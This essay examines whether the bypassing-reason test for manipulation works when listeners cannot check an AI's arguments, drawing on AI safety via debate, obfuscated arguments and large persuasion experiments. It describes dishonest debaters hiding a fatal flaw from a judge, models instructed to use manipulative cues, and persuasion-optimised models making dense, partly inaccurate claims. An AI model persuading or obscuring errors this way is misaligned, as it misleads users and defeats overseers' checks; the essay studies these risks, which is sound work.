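# Does the bypassing-reason test for manipulation still work when people cannot check an AI's arguments?

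## What is the bypassing-reason test, and what does it assume about the listener?

Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually think is wrong. Guilt trips and gaslighting are everyday examples. Rational persuasion changes someone's mind by giving reasons and evidence that the person can weigh, while coercion works through force or threats. Philosophers agree on roughly this much but disagree about what makes influence manipulative.

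The line matters most when consent is at stake. According to *The Ethics of Manipulation* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised 2026), medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of a patient's consent. The line now also matters for conversational AI systems, which advise people on health, money and politics. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people who use leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more.

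The bypassing-reason test is a common way to distinguish manipulation from other kinds of influence. It counts influence as manipulation when it changes a person's belief or choice without passing through their reasoning. The test is simple and gets many cases right, but it assumes that listeners can use their reasoning to assess the arguments they hear. That assumption may not hold when an AI system gives arguments its listener cannot check.

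### A clear failure, a clear pass and a case in between

Suppose that subliminal advertising worked the way people commonly imagine, and a "Drink Coke" message too brief to notice sent cinema audiences to the counter. The message would change what people do without their deliberation contributing anything, so the influence would fail the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses this case as a thought experiment, while warning that the real technique almost certainly has no such power.

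Suppose a traveller plans to catch a train on Sunday, and a friend points out that the line has no Sunday service and hands over the timetable. The traveller checks it, sees that the friend is right, and changes the plan. This clearly passes the test. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, works with a definition by the philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. One person rationally persuades another to adopt an attitude if four conditions hold: the persuader brings the change about; the persuader does so only by giving reasons for the attitude; the other person adopts it on the basis of recognising at least some of those reasons; and the persuader intends all of this. The friend meets all four conditions, but the subliminal advertiser does not, because the advertiser gives no reasons for the audience to recognise.

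Borderline cases show that "bypass" needs a more precise definition. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that it has a 90% survival rate than when they hear that it has a 10% fatality rate. These patients deliberate about a true figure, but the wording also affects their choice. On the strictest reading of the test, this is not a bypass, because the patients deliberated. A broader reading, which Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend, equates manipulation with hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. That probably includes the framing effect. An even broader reading treats any non-rational influence on deliberation as a bypass.

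Each reading has a drawback. The strict one misses guilt trips and nagging, which leave the target thinking the whole time. The broadest one wrongly counts dressing up for a job interview as manipulation. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as trickery or as pressure instead. The choice among the readings matters little for uncheckable arguments, since none of them counts a fully explicit argument as manipulation.

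### Recognising reasons and reacting to them

It plausibly matters whether an influence went through someone's reasoning because reasoning lets the evidence affect what the person believes. Philosophers call a belief reason-responsive if it would have been different had the reasons been relevantly different. The traveller's belief is reason-responsive, because the traveller would have kept the plan if the timetable had shown a Sunday train. The cinema-goer's impulse was not responsive to reasons in this way, since the flashed message would have had the same effect even if the drink had been poisonous.

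John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza made responsiveness to reasons central to their theory of moral responsibility. They divided it into receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to react to them. They were writing about action, but the division is also quite useful for understanding belief.

A person can have one of the two capacities, recognising reasons and reacting to them, without the other. A smoker who understands exactly why she should stop, but lights up anyway, recognises the reason and fails to react to it. A juror who would acquit at once on a good alibi, but does not speak the language in which the witness is giving one, has the opposite problem. He is attentive and fair-minded, but no amount of concentration will help him understand the alibi. Most discussions of manipulation focus on influences that interfere with a person's will or attention,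 but the juror's verdict fails to respond to the evidence even though neither is impaired.

### How developers and regulators use the test

AI developers have adopted the bypassing-reason test with few changes. The fullest version comes from Google DeepMind. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define rational persuasion as a process that has transparent goals, supplies relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and leaves the person room to reflect. They add that it succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's own rational scrutiny. They define manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening the person's capacity to reason, either by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information.

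Akbulut and colleagues based their measurements on that definition. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, people rated a belief about public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. They then talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro model or, in the control group, turned over information cards. Afterwards they gave their final view and decided whether to act on it. The researchers instructed the model to use specific manipulative cues in some conversations. In others, they gave it only a covert goal and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. They used the number of cues as a proxy for harm in the process, and the change in belief and behaviour as a proxy for harm in the outcome. How often the model used cues did not consistently predict how successful it was.

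This is a sensible way to look for manipulation as they define it. But neither quantity measures whether an argument was sound, or whether the participant could have told. A bad argument with no manipulative cues has a cue count of zero, and the shift in belief it causes looks the same as the shift from a good argument.

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, contains the test almost word for word. It defines manipulation as influencing people through illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency". Legitimate means include sharing evidence, giving demonstrations, making accurate and relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest, and offering well-reasoned arguments. Anthropic concedes that the line between manipulative and respectful influence is ethically complicated, and expects the question to become more pressing as AI systems gain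 epistemic advantages over people.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits using its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it wrote that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. That addresses the motive behind the advice, but an adviser with no agenda can still be wrong in a way the user cannot notice.

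Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on AI persuasion, come closest to requiring that arguments be checkable. They describe rational persuasion as transparent and "publicly interrogable" argument, and manipulation as the covert exploitation of weaknesses in someone's decision-making. They doubt that a bright line separates the two, and place the selective use of true facts in between. However, "publicly interrogable" doesn't specify who must be able to question the argument. Anyone may question a proof in a mathematics journal, for example, but very few people know enough to do it well.

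Regulators and advisory bodies emphasize other features of manipulation. Bengio and colleagues list "influence and manipulation" under malicious use, alongside criminal activity and cyberattacks, and discuss risks to human autonomy separately, as a systemic risk. As Akbulut and colleagues read it, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The mention of subliminal techniques recalls the Coke example. But the bypassing-reason test has no harm threshold, and under that test a person can be manipulated without being harmed.

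### The patient and the sixty-step argument

Suppose a patient has to choose between two treatments and asks an AI system which one to take. The system recommends one and argues for it in sixty steps, starting from trial data. In some steps it chooses which trials to include. In others it corrects for participants who dropped out, combines the results, or adjusts them for the patient's age and other illnesses. The system does not flatter, frighten or hurry her, and it shows her every step. She reads all sixty, thinks hard, finds nothing wrong and agrees.

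Her case passes the test on every reading of "bypass". She deliberated, which satisfies the strict reading. The influence was not hidden, because she knew that the system was trying to convince her and how. It also worked through premises and inferences, which are as rational as any means of influence.

Suppose there are two versions of the story. In one, the argument is sound. In the other, one of the statistical corrections is wrong for this kind of data, and with the right correction the other treatment comes out ahead. The patient has no training in statistics. She reads the argument the same way in both versions, gives that step the same attention, and agrees, so the test gives the same result in both.

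One could fairly reply that the verdict should be the same, because the bypassing-reason test is a test for manipulation, not error, and a doctor who makes an honest mistake has not manipulated anyone. That would settle the matter if people used the test only to judge the persuader's conduct, but they also rely on it for reassurance. They assume that if nobody bypassed their reasoning, they had a proper chance to reject the claim and can stand behind the belief they ended up with. The patient with the faulty argument never had that chance. The fault also need not be an honest mistake. A system that chose the wrong correction because it led to the answer its owner preferred could produce the same sixty steps, and the patient's reasoning would be just as engaged.

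An outside observer can classify cases better if the definitions count only genuine reasons as "reasons". Mitchell and Douglas require the persuader to give reasons, and Anthropic asks that arguments be well-reasoned. If a fallacious argument contains no genuine reason for its conclusion, then the patient in the second version was not rationally persuaded. But this doesn't help the patient herself, who would need to know whether the argument was sound to know which kind of influence she had undergone.

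### The assumption about scrutiny

The definitions assume that scrutiny would expose a bad argument. Akbulut and colleagues come closest to saying so, because they require an argument to survive scrutiny to count as successful rational persuasion. That requirement matters only if bad arguments tend to fail scrutiny.

Suppose a listener rejects a share *d* of unsound arguments and mistakenly rejects a share *f* of sound ones. The odds that an argument she accepts is sound are then the odds before she examined it, multiplied by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*). For illustration, say that half the arguments she meets are sound. If she rejects 90% of the unsound ones and 10% of the sound ones, 90% of what she accepts is sound. If she rejects 20% of the unsound ones and 5% of the sound ones, the figure falls to about 54%. If the two rates are equal, it stays at 50%. The bypassing-reason test detects only her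 effort, which helps only to the extent that it widens the gap between the two rates.

The same point can be put in terms of reason-responsiveness. The patient would have rejected the conclusion if she had noticed an error, but it isn't true that she would have rejected it if there had been an error. She reacts perfectly well to the reasons she recognises, but she has trouble recognising them.

So the statement that an argument "went through her reasoning" can mean any of three things:

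- **Engagement:** she attended to the argument and thought about it, and her thinking led to the belief.
- **Ability:** she had the knowledge, time and tools to establish whether the argument was sound.
- **Tracking:** her belief depended on the argument's quality, so that she would not have held it had the argument been bad.

The bypassing-reason test does not distinguish between engaging with an argument and being able to check it, though a listener can easily do one without the other. The patient engages with the argument but cannot check its sixty steps. A statistician who could check them might instead skim them and accept them because the conclusion matches what her own doctor said.

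Having both does not guarantee tracking either. McKenna points out that people may accept a message full of arguments for some other reason, such as its fit with their political values. Those values can also bias someone who weighs the arguments carefully, leading that person to give them more weight than they deserve. Tracking can even occur without ability. If a hospital passed on only arguments that independent statisticians had verified, the patient's beliefs would track the quality of the arguments even though she could not judge any of them and her own reasoning had little to do with it.

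According to the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological model of persuasion that McKenna summarises, people process a message slowly and deliberately when they are motivated and likely to assess its merits. Personal importance is one source of that motivation, so one would expect patients to engage closely with advice about their own treatment. But patients do not learn which statistical correction was right by caring more about the answer.

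The confusion does little damage between people of similar knowledge. Someone who thinks carefully about a friend's argument over a timetable can usually tell whether it is any good, so engagement is a decent sign of tracking. The sign gets weaker as the gap in knowledge widens, as it long has between patients and specialists. AI systems add a further difficulty. Jones and Bergen note that developers can reward a model directly for persuading its readers, and that such training might produce arguments that exploit weaknesses in people's vigilance and persuade in ways the model's operators cannot understand. Such training favours whichever unsound arguments listeners fail to reject, which lowers *d* in the calculation. A listener could think as hard as ever and not notice the change.

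## How can an argument pass every check a person makes and still be wrong?

An argument can pass every check a person makes because people usually check only some of its steps, and a single error in the others may make the conclusion false. The patient with the sixty-step argument had a simpler problem, because she could not have judged the faulty correction even if someone had pointed it out. But even if she could judge any single step given a little time, she would still have to find the faulty one.

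Researchers have studied this problem most closely in work on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a less capable judge decides. The judge gets more help than an ordinary listener because a capable opponent is trying to expose any error. If even the opponent cannot find the error, someone reading the argument alone has little chance of finding it.

### Judging one part in place of the whole

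*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner.

In an example from "AI Safety via Debate", one system suggests Alaska for a vacation and the other suggests Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to consider the point where one side has no further reply, not everything that matters to the choice.

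Suppose, for example, that one system, Alice, claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can't count them, but she can test whether a single number is prime. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, picks a half that is wrong. Alice then splits that half in the same way, Bob picks again, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. The judge has done only simple arithmetic and one test, but the result is evidence about the whole range because Bob would have led the judge to an error if there had been one.

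Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show where this claim holds. In a first experiment, two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge, a simple image classifier, received only the pixels they revealed. It recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% from the debates. This is encouraging, but both debaters could see the whole image, so the honest one could always look for pixels that contradicted the lie.

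Their theoretical result covers PSPACE, a very large class of problems that contains everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long that takes. But the result depends on a similar advantage, because the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and so can always find the error. Irving and colleagues did wonder whether a real debater might slip in a statement with a hidden flaw that the other failed to point out.

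### Debates between people about physics

In 2019 a team at OpenAI began testing debate with people in place of AI systems, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. Two debaters who understood the physics question argued in front of a judge who did not. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but confuse most people. One problem is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

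At first, the debates were unreliable, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. When the debaters could write whatever they liked, the dishonest one dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the discussion away from the weak part of the argument.

The team then made the rules stricter. Each debater had to break an argument into a few short claims, and the next round dealt with just one disputed claim. A dishonest debater could still exploit ambiguity, for example by using "the iceberg" to mean the ice together with the air inside it in one place and only the ice in another, depending on which claim was disputed. The team therefore added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy has no record of what came later, so it can't pick the meaning that turns out to be convenient, and has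 to commit to one or risk contradicting itself. Human debaters can only approximate this procedure because it requires an exact copy of the opponent, which is possible with an AI system.

These fixes dealt with evasion and ambiguity, but both assume that the honest debater knows where the error is. While playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further, Barnes found a case where that assumption failed. She was confident that, without friction, the water had to travel equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say which step had failed.

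The judge might find the perpetual motion argument more convincing, but she would then be weighing two large arguments against each other in a subject she doesn't understand. Debate is meant to make that unnecessary.

### The structure of an obfuscated argument

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often produce an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, even for someone who knows the conclusion is false. Such an argument needs only a few flawed steps, perhaps one, among so many that a search is unlikely to reach them. Neither debater knows where the flaws are, and the judge cannot independently tell whether a competent opponent would have found a flaw if there was one.

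The honest debater can then say only that some step must be wrong, and that any particular step is unlikely to be the wrong one. This is true but doesn't help the judge much, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument and two debaters who disagree about whether it is likely to contain a flaw. Checking a step is unlikely to tell her which case she is in, because every step of the sound argument is correct and so is almost every step of the obfuscated one.

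An expert can know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step of the argument is wrong, because people often have separate evidence about the conclusion. Barnes could rely on the impossibility of perpetual motion, and an accountant can tell from the bank balance that the books contain a mistake without knowing which entry is wrong.

The prime-counting game fails for the same reason. Suppose Bob knows the true total for the whole range but can only estimate the count for each half. He knows that Alice's total is wrong, but he has to guess which half to challenge. If her count contains a single error among a million numbers, Bob must guess right twenty times in a row to lead the judge to it, which happens about once in a million debates. In all the others, the judge tests a number Alice is right about. Google DeepMind researchers write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and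 Security* (2025) that the opponent of an obfuscated argument can do no better than guess at random.

It is much less certain how often this would happen in practice. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and they published three examples. Their judges had passed a screening test of attention and critical reasoning, so carelessness was not the obvious explanation for the judges' difficulty. But when a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was "Not systematically". In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Barnes said they had not robustly shown the effect in experiments. They had come up with a number of these arguments, "eyeballed them" and concluded that a practised debater could probably produce more.

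Later work relies heavily on those examples. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls obfuscated arguments the primary failure mode known from earlier research, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues write in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that obfuscation emerged naturally in earlier empirical work. Both papers cite Barnes's 2020 results. There is good evidence that obfuscated arguments are possible, but not that they are common. Debate can help when the honest side knows where the error is, and human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) became more accurate after hearing a debate.

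### The RSA-2048 example

The clearest example comes from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Nobody has publicly recovered those primes, although fast tests can show whether a number this size is prime without finding its factors.

Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a fast test, which shows that it does, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. One part of the proof is that a certain lemma is true, and the other is that this lemma implies the test is always right when it reports that a number has such factors.

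The dishonest debater picks a dividing point and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below it and none above it, and so has no prime factors at all. At least one of the first two claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which. A debater who could reliably identify the false claim could repeat the process on smaller and smaller ranges and soon factor the number.

The dishonest debater can copy this complaint by insisting that the proof about the primality test also contains an error in some unknown place. If the debaters keep breaking their claims into smaller ones, the judge eventually reaches a small claim that one side calls correct and the other calls probably correct. That claim is always true if it comes from the honest argument and almost always true if it comes from the dishonest one, where it is false only if the debaters have happened to find a factor.

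*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the theory of debate, describes a version with many ranges instead of two. The dishonest side claims that each range contains no factor. At most two of those claims are false, and the opponent has no better way to find a false one than to check them all.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the two arguments look very different. A proof that a primality test works is fairly short, and finding a mistake in it is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. The honest debater might be able to explain this to the judge. If nobody has found a mistake in the proof, that is some evidence that it contains none. But nobody would expect to find a factor in any given range even if there was one, so failing to find one is very little evidence that none exists.

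The example proves that people can know a conclusion is false, have the whole argument in front of them and still have no practical way to find the false step. It doesn't settle whether a judge would mistake such an argument for a sound one. That depends on whether obfuscated arguments about ordinary subjects look any different from honest ones.

### Why honest arguments look the same

Honest arguments can be long and complex too, even though these are the most obvious warning signs. Barnes and Christiano also wrote out parts of honest arguments for two of the physics questions. One already had around thirty steps with less than half of it unpacked. The other, about three icebergs, had more than twenty steps on a single branch before it reached a claim simple enough to judge directly. These arguments were also fragile, because an error in any one of many steps could make the whole argument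 fail.

The judge also had to make very fine distinctions. On the simplest claims in the honest arguments, the two debaters' confidence never differed by much more than 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim about physics, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

Unfamiliar reasoning is another possible sign of dishonesty. A dishonest debater starts with the conclusion and builds an argument for it, so the argument does not reflect how anyone came to believe the conclusion. But the same can be true when an honest expert talks to a layperson. Experts use concepts and shortcuts that they trust from long experience. To convince someone without that experience, they have to either justify the shortcuts or do without them, and both can produce a long argument unlike their own thinking.

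An expert may still suspect that the argument is wrong. Barnes said in the interview that an obfuscated argument about mechanics might look "a bit fishy" to her, because arguments about energy are usually simpler than arguments about forces. For quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. The judge is in that position for every subject in which she needs help. The expert can tell her that the argument looks suspicious, but if the suspicion comes from having solved hundreds of similar problems, the expert may have no short way to justify it.

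Obfuscated arguments might still have some recognisable feature. A commenter on the 2024 post pointed out that their structure is quite constrained, because they have to spread a small chance of error over many steps. This is easy when the question is about factors but may be hard in many other subjects, and people may be able to tell which ones. That seems plausible, but nobody has yet provided a test that a layperson could apply to the sixty steps of a medical argument.

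### What a partial check is worth

Some simple arithmetic shows why checking a few steps helps so little. The numbers in this part are illustrations, not measurements.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps and is either entirely sound or contains exactly one flaw, which makes its conclusion false. The listener can judge any step perfectly, but she has time for only ten, which she picks at random. If there is a flaw, she finds it 10% of the time. Say she starts out thinking that the argument is as likely to be sound as not. After ten clean checks, her confidence that it is sound should be

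0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 53%.

Ten accurate checks have raised her confidence in the argument by less than three percentage points. Fifty clean checks would raise it to 67%, and she would need 89 to reach 90%. An opponent who knew where the flaw was could help her far more by pointing it out. But if she can judge only one step and the opponent has to guess which one to show her, the opponent will pick the flawed step 1% of the time.

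An argument can still be wrong after a person has checked every step, because people are rarely certain about any of them. Suppose a listener is 99% confident in each step of a 100-step argument, and that errors in different steps are independent. Her confidence that every step is right should then be 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%. To be 95% confident that they are all right, she would need to be about 99.95% confident in each one. Few people can tell the difference between being 99% and 99.95% sure of a claim about physics or statistics.

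Real errors are often not independent. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each 99% likely to be true. If all the steps depend on the same assumption, they may be either all true or all false, and the whole argument could be as likely as 99%. At the other extreme is an obfuscated argument, in which exactly one of the 100 steps is false and nobody knows which. Each step is still 99% likely to be true, but the argument is certainly unsound, just as every ticket in a lottery will almost certainly lose even though one has to win. Someone who checks the steps one at a time and finds each very likely has made no mistake about any of them, but would still be wrong to accept the conclusion.

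Partial checking can work well on a long argument if many steps would have to be wrong for the conclusion to be false. Suppose the 100 steps are separate pieces of evidence that support one another, so the conclusion would be false only if at least twenty of them were wrong. Ten random checks would then find at least one bad step about 90% of the time, and ten clean checks would raise the listener's confidence from 50% to at least 91%. Barnes and Christiano themselves think a judge can trust a large argument if it would take many flaws to make it wrong, or if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw.

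### Responding to every step but not to the argument

The listener who checks ten steps responds to reasons at each of them. If any of those ten had been bad, she would have rejected it and the conclusion. But she accepts a sound argument every time and an argument with one flaw nine times out of ten, so her final verdict hardly depends on whether the argument is sound.

So a belief can pass the bypassing-reason test and be reason-responsive in its parts without being reason-responsive as a whole. In the previous section's terms, she has engagement, and ability for any single step, but very little tracking. Teaching her more statistics would help her judge each step, but she still wouldn't know which of the others to look at.

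She reasoned about only ten steps and took the other ninety on trust, so one could object that the influence did not really pass through her reasoning. But if taking steps on trust counted as a bypass, nearly everything people learn from doctors, engineers and textbooks would bypass their reasoning too, and the test would no longer separate manipulation from ordinary teaching.

The problem can arise even when the persuader doesn't intend to mislead. If judges accept obfuscated arguments about as often as sound ones, debate training will reward both.

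### Should people distrust all long arguments?

If obfuscated arguments are long and nobody can pick them out, a cautious person might reject every long argument that she can't check in full. This would protect her from obfuscated arguments, but she would also reject sound ones. If half of the arguments she rejects are sound, she would lose fifty sound arguments out of every hundred, without learning which ones they were.

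Sometimes that loss is acceptable. A person who hears a long argument for sending her savings to a stranger can refuse and be no worse off than before. But the patient has to choose one of the two treatments whatever she thinks of the argument. If she ignores it, she will fall back on her first impression or on what someone else tells her, and neither is obviously more reliable.

She could instead ask for a shorter argument, and often she should. But a short argument she can follow may not exist. Barnes and Christiano think that experts are often justified in being 90% confident, but can far less often write, in a reasonable time, an argument that would let a layperson verify every step and become equally confident. They also believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough to verify. This is their judgement, not an experimental result,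 but it fits how people ordinarily depend on specialists.

A milder policy is to lower one's confidence as arguments get longer, because 100 steps that are each fairly likely can easily be less likely than not to all be true. It is therefore a mistake to feel 99% sure of a conclusion because each step seemed 99% sure. But the policy lowers confidence in sound and unsound arguments by the same amount, so it reduces overconfidence without helping people tell the two apart.

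Distrusting fragile arguments, whatever their length, would be more precise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build this idea into prover-estimator debate, a newer form of debate in which one side has to assign probabilities to the other's claims. They argue that people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on the precise way that many imprecise judgements combine. Their method can accept a long argument if small changes in the probabilities of its steps would not overturn the conclusion. But it also rejects some correct arguments that are fragile, because it can't distinguish them from incorrect ones.

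For the patient, this means asking how much the recommendation depends on each step. If a dozen separate trials all favour the same treatment, one bad correction probably won't change the recommendation, and checking a few of the trials tells her something useful. But in her case, a single statistical correction decides which treatment comes out ahead. If she rejected all arguments that depend on a single step, she would avoid the faulty version but also reject the sound one.

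## Do AI systems already out-argue people's ability to check?

In text conversations about politics, AI systems probably already make arguments that people can't adequately check. The most persuasive systems put several factual claims into each reply, more than anyone could look up before the next reply, and people seem largely unable to tell which claims are accurate. The main evidence comes from two sets of large experiments on persuasion. Neither set measured whether participants tried to check the claims, so it is unclear how much checking would have helped.

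A listener could settle many of these claims individually with a search engine, but the conversation would end before she had checked more than a few. Lack of time is a simpler obstacle than an obfuscated argument, because nobody has to hide an error where a listener is unlikely to find it.

### What makes an AI system persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 language models argued for 707 political positions in conversations with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group.

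The researchers varied the size of the model, its training, what it knew about the participant, and its strategy. The most effective training method used a reward model, a second AI system that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn the persuader drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to change the participant's mind the most. The researchers set the strategy with one of eight prompts. One just told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Others told it to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, draw out the participant's views before arguing, or present a lot of facts and evidence.

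The prompt that asked for facts worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The moral appeals and the listening-first strategy did worse than the basic prompt. Personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of this to information density, which they define as the number of fact-checkable claims the AI makes in a conversation. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extracted 466,769 such claims from the transcripts. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

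Information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the experimental conditions, and 75% among models that their developers had already trained for public use. These figures compare combinations of model, training and prompt, so they don't explain why one participant changed her mind and another didn't. They are also associations, because the researchers randomly assigned the prompts but not the claims in the replies, and a prompt that asks for facts may change other things about a reply too.

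### Why accuracy fell

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of the human fact-checkers. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. With the facts prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With the other prompts, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. Using the reward model to choose replies made the openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

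Hackenburg and colleagues found little evidence that false claims are more persuasive, even though a speaker can invent exactly the statistic an argument needs. When they told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. That test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But they also compared all the conditions and found that, for a given total number of claims, having more inaccurate ones wasn't associated with more persuasion.

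The inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product of making more claims. A model that has to produce 25 relevant claims instead of 10 will probably include some that are less well founded, although the researchers did not test this explanation directly.

This is only mildly reassuring. False claims can become common even if they are only about as persuasive as true ones, because selecting replies for persuasiveness would not remove them. If listeners had noticed and discounted inaccurate claims, choosing the most persuasive replies should have favoured accuracy, but it slightly reduced it. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, the AI made 22.5 claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, or roughly seven inaccurate claims. The average was 5.6 claims per conversation with 16% inaccurate, or about one.

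### Debaters, canvassers and a slower AI

People have always faced persuaders who know more than they do, so it matters whether AI systems are more persuasive than skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing the two, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and all of them had the facts prompt in the three experiments on political attitudes. The listeners were not told whether they were talking to a person.

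The human persuaders were skilled and had good reasons to try hard. The selected laypeople were the best of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and did an average of eight hours of paid research. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The best performer in each of the three groups won £1,000.

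| Human persuaders | Number | Change in listeners' attitudes compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then tried to close the gap by coaching the humans. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. The AI still led them by 4.1 points.

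Limiting the AI's speed and message length worked much better. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). It made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. Listeners also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. These ratings fell by more than their ratings of how understood they felt or how much they enjoyed the conversation.

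This is better evidence than the correlations in the *Science* paper, because the researchers changed the AI's output. But they changed speed and length together, so either could be responsible. The number of claims can't fully explain the results. The coached debaters' 54% increase was only 1.6 claims, which implies that they made fewer than five per conversation, yet they did as well as a slowed-down AI that made twelve.

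In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from the same firm asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. So the AI was also better at getting people to give small amounts of real money. It is less clear here that information explains the AI's advantage. The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, but listeners rated it above the canvassers on every persuasive technique the researchers asked about, and the largest differences were in getting people to plan a donation and building their commitment step by step.

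### How a listener can be outrun

The attitude experiments suggest a simple mechanism, in which the AI gives reasons that look relevant faster than anyone can verify them. It makes 37 claims in six or seven replies. If a listener needed two minutes to look up each claim, she would need about 75 minutes to check them all, but the conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. In that time she could check perhaps seven claims, even if she never read or wrote a message.

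Each of these claims may be easy to verify, but the listener doesn't have time to establish whether the whole case is sound, so it is still an uncheckable argument. The AI can make such a case without appealing to her emotions or using any of the manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted.

Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't settle why extra claims persuade, so we can't tell whether this persuasion exploits a bias. Each claim may add a little weight, as evidence should. More claims may also raise the chance that one of them matters to the particular listener. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. This mental shortcut is reasonable among humans, because someone who can produce twenty relevant facts on the spot usually knows the subject. It is much less reliable when the speaker can generate twenty plausible claims in a second,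 whether or not they are true.

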